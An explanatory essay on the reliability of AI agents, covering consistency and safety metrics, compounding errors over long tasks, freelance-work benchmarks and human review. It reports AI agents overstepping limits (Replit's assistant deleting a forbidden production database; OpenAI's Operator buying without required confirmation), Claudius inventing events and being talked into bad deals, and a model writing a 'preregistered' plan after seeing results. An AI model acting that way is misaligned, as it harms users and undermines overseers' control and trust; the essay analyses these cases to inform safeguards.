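In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object that most experiments evaluate one answer at a time. Their example is a programmer who at first accepts an AI assistant's code, checks it more carefully after finding mistakes, and relaxes again when it seems reliable. An assistant that expresses doubt may be less pleasant to use at first but help the programmer learn when to check its work. The paper draws on a workshop and reports no measurements, so the size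 of this effect is unknown. But one-hour sessions like those in the two recent experiments give people little chance to learn where a model fails, and are too short to show whether people stop checking after months of correct answers.

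## Language-model agents at work

An *agent* is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours. A wrong answer to a test question does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake can delete files or spend money before anyone has seen it.

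The expert systems of the 1980s were brittle because each one covered a single task and had no rules for anything else. General-purpose models accept almost any request in ordinary language, so they seldom fail in that way. But it is harder to say where they stop working reliably, because their developers did not build them for any one task.

### Mistakes that don't look human

Institutions have learned to expect certain mistakes from people. Casinos rotate their dealers, who make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments to avoid leaving one inside a patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that language models need new safeguards because their mistakes are stranger than people's, regardless of how frequent or severe they are. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get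 others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. In their account, a model's errors are scattered across topics, are stated as confidently as its correct answers, and can depend on the wording of the question. This makes it risky to use a model on long problems, because it may understand what makes a product profitable and then "forget what money is".

Newer evidence suggests that the errors are less scattered than this. In the 952-question experiment, people and GPT-5-mini got the same questions wrong more often than expected by chance. Agents that attempt freelance work also have recognisable strengths and weaknesses. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), they do best at sound effects, logos, reports and gathering data, and worst at jobs with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right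 from every side.

However, these strengths and weaknesses don't match what people find difficult. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the agents still fail at it. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A manager who uses the time an employee needs to predict how hard a job will be for an agent will often be wrong.

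### Measuring reliability

Testing the claims about confidence and wording takes repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four aspects of reliability from the engineers who certify aircraft, reactors and cars:

- *consistency*: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
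- *robustness*: whether it still works when conditions change slightly
- *predictability*: whether its confidence indicates that it has succeeded
- *safety*: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm follows

To measure consistency of outcome, they ran each task several times and calculated the share of successes, *p*. The agent's score is the average over all tasks of:

(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score for that task is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four approvals would give a score of 0.36, and five would give 1.

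Two agents with the same accuracy of 60 per cent can therefore score very differently. If one always completes the same six tasks out of ten, it scores 1, and its owner can avoid giving it the other four. If another completes each task in three of five runs, it scores 0.04, and nobody can tell beforehand which customers will get the right answer. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy. The score can also be too high when it is based on only five runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, although its true consistency is 0.

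Inconsistency also widens the gap between what an agent can do and what it can be trusted to do. Over five independent attempts at each task, the agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every task will succeed at least once on 99 per cent of them, but all five times on only 8 per cent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, a result OpenAI published in November 2026. The model's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 to 92.5 per cent, so the figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to inconsistency.

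Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers, since machines don't tire. If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five attempts will be right 99 per cent of the time. If the agent is right 60 per cent of the time, the vote will be right only 68 per cent of the time. The method suits questions better than actions, because an action such as issuing a refund takes effect each time it is repeated.

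To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent. But permanently deleting a company's documents is far more than four times as bad as putting one in the wrong folder. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, a difference that an average hides. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason.

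### What fifteen models did

The researchers used two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the 26 tasks from τ-bench, an agent serves airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data.

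Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Rewording instructions lowered performance the most. Most models coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. For example, a traveller who asks for a flight on "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" might get a booking for the wrong day. The newest models were generally a little better. These results support Schneier and Sanders on wording, but they also point out that people's answers to opinion polls change with the phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues did not give the reworded tasks to people,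 so their results can't show whether models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

The claim about confidence is partly out of date. When the researchers asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work, the newer models' average confidence was much closer to their success rate. But they were not always more confident on tasks they had completed than on tasks they had failed. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on the airline tasks, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. An owner who wants to check only the doubtful work needs agents with this ability, and its absence also limited the routing rules in the experiments on human-AI teams.

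The study used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and only one *harness* for each. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Another language model judged the rule violations and may have judged some wrongly. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their developers have since replaced.

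The overall score also depends on choices that other researchers might not make. Part of it measures whether an agent took the same steps and used the same amount of computing each time. An agent therefore loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route, though the route matters to an auditor and not to most customers. The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the average. However, consistency of outcome was low even when measured separately, and that matters to anyone who uses an agent.

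### A hundred steps

A small error rate per step becomes a large chance of failure over a long task. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the per-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent with a 99 per cent success rate per step would therefore complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
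|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People make errors in long tasks but still finish them because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. HEART gives an error probability of 0.003 for following a procedure with some checking, so 100 such steps would contain at least one error about 26 per cent of the time. An agent can also correct its mistakes. If a programming agent makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but finds and repairs nine in ten of those errors by running tests, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

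Recovery depends on whether the agent can notice a mistake and undo it. It can do both when a test fails, but may be unable to do either after sending a payment to the wrong account. One mistake can also lead to others because the agent reads its own earlier output and may treat an invented fact as established. The steps are then not independent, so the simple calculation is too optimistic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends tying each reasoning step to earlier premises or a verified result from a tool, which would stop some errors before they spread.

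METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes what a model can do with a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes a given share of the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. A 50 per cent horizon is much longer than an 80 per cent horizon for the same model, and the accumulation of errors helps to explain why. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work, and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, then:

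chance of completing a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Under this formula, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 97 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. METR estimates its horizons from test results, not from this formula, so the measured gaps can be wider or narrower. But the example shows that someone who needs work to be right nearly every time could rely on such a model only for tasks much shorter than five hours.

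Time horizons also depend on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model. The Center for AI Safety accepts this for fields such as coding, but found that success rates on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly with project length. Accumulated error therefore can't be the main reason agents fail at those projects. Many of the projects probably contain one part that the agent can't do at all, such as operating a particular program, and a short project can contain one as easily as a long project can.

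### Replit's deleted database

Replit's AI assistant for building software deleted a production database, which holds the live data of a working service. Rabanser and colleagues note that the assistant's instructions forbade this. In an average success rate, the deletion would count as one failed task, the same as misnaming a file.

An instruction not to delete anything makes deletion less likely but can't prevent it, because the instruction is only part of the text the model reads. Permissions can prevent deletion, because separate software can refuse the command whatever the model outputs.

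Suppose a model obeys such an instruction in 99.9 per cent of the sessions in which it might otherwise delete something. A developer who tests 100 such sessions has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no violation. Over 1,000 such sessions with customers, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one deletion. One failure in 1,000 demands is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, which is respectable for a safety function. But a company with thousands of users would reach 1,000 demands quickly, and denying the agent permission to delete live data has few drawbacks.

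### Anthropic's shop

The AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and used a messaging service to deal with customers, who were Anthropic's staff. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

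In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. According to Anthropic, it found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods. But it passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

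It also gave discount codes to staff who asked for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, it agreed and announced an end to the codes, then started offering them again within days. A human shopkeeper might be too generous, but would be unlikely to accept the argument, announce a new policy and forget it the same week. Anthropic said learning and memory were major difficulties, since the model could not process the shop's whole history at once and relied on notes.

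On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after describing a meeting, also invented, at which somebody had explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not work out what triggered the episode or exactly how it ended. The episode is close to the kind of mistake Schneier and Sanders had described a few months earlier.

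Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Its new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before replying to a request. The shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

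Anthropic credits the set procedures with much of the improvement and compares them to checklists in a human workplace. However, it changed the model, tools and instructions together and did not run the old model with the new tools. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. The improvement is real, but nobody can tell how much of it came from a better model.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to control the first. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is consistent with the evidence on shared errors. A third agent, which designed and ordered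 merchandise, was more useful because it had a separate job.

The shop remained easy to exploit. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the executive agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave more like an obliging friend than a trader. As with the Go programs, people who set out to find weaknesses revealed more about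 them than ordinary business did.

### Paid remote work

The shop was a single case, with customers who enjoyed causing trouble. The *Remote Labor Index* gives broader evidence. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if a client would accept it as at least as good.

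The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test appeared in October 2025, and on 15.8 per cent in July 2026. By 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 per cent.

Some of the earlier rise comes from better set-ups rather than better models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each project until it approved the work or the money ran out. The older models had weaker set-ups.

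Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that performance on tasks like these correlates with usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job. The freelance projects, for example, come with a written brief and all the necessary files, and the agent never has to talk to the client.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even when an agent completes most of a task, a person may still have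 to find out which part is missing.

### Whether brittleness is shrinking

Some expect brittleness to disappear as models become larger and more capable. A model trained on more material should meet fewer inputs unlike any in its training, and a more capable model should handle those inputs more sensibly. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view. The test requires models to work out unfamiliar environments, where a brittle system should fail, and people can solve every one of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of about 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and 62.7 per cent in September, when GPT-6 Astra took it.

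On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The same model's shortfall fell from 37.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the lower score understated what it could do with suitable support. An operating envelope therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a company that replaces the software around a model needs to test the new system even if the model stays the same.

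Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks than older ones did. They concede that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic work, so two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same few tasks each time or on different ones.

The remaining failures also seem to be changing. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an entrepreneurship professor who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release writes that its weaknesses now lie in taste and judgement rather than simple errors. He asked it to turn a famously hard literature course from 1941 into an engaging website. He found no major errors, but thought the first version was joyless and the second childish. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about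 it, but had noticed none of them itself. When he asked for a research paper with a preregistered plan, which researchers publish before they see their results, the model never published the plan and wrote parts of it after earlier results were available.

Other users describe similar problems. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by thezvi, includes an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that mentions "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research only loosely connected to the problem. These are impressions and expert opinions, not failure rates, and a human assistant can also misread a vague request. If they are right, brittleness has become rarer but harder to notice. A reader needs more knowledge to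 notice that a plausible paper exaggerates its novelty than to notice that an AI agent can't deliver snacks in a blazer.

### Approving and reviewing an agent's work

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need less reliability when a person reviews their work before it takes effect. They think this is how coding assistants became popular despite their faults. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but should not work alone. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure how many failures reviewers catch. In the experiment on AI safety tasks, raters who saw a model's suggestions were less likely to correct its errors than raters who worked unaided.

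Agents' work can also take effort to check. One freelance project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer would discover the model's flaws only by opening it in the right program.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate such reviews with another agent, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. For newer models, the agent approved two to three times as much work as people did. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. A client who relied on it would pay for a lot of bad work. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, however, so it could still help a developer compare two versions.

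Human review can be worthwhile even when most of the work is bad. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on each agent's result and catches every unacceptable one, and a person then redoes each rejected project from scratch. At the October 2025 success rate of 2.5 per cent, trying an agent first would take about 30 hours of human time per project, slightly more than having a person do it from the start. At 41.3 per cent, it would take about 19 hours. But if the reviewer passed one bad result in ten at that higher success rate, about one in eight of the accepted agent results would be faulty.

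Some companies have left customers to check chatbots' answers themselves. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that he should have checked elsewhere, but a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages.

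Requiring approval before each action gives a person control only if the agent can't bypass the requirement. OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. In the second phase of its shop, Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a person. Human review also depends on what the reviewer knows. The agents dropped the onion contract only after someone who knew an obscure law happened to see it.

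Frequent requests for approval can also recreate the conditions for automation complacency. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful request about once every five days. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, people who had other tasks and a consistently reliable machine caught only about a third of the faults the machine missed. A reviewer who caught harmful requests at that rate would approve about one a week.

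If the software requested approval only for irreversible actions, it might make five requests a day instead of 200, and the reviewer could spend 40 times as long on each. If those requests included all the harmful actions, about one in 25 would deserve a refusal, which is often enough to give the reviewer a reason to keep reading them.
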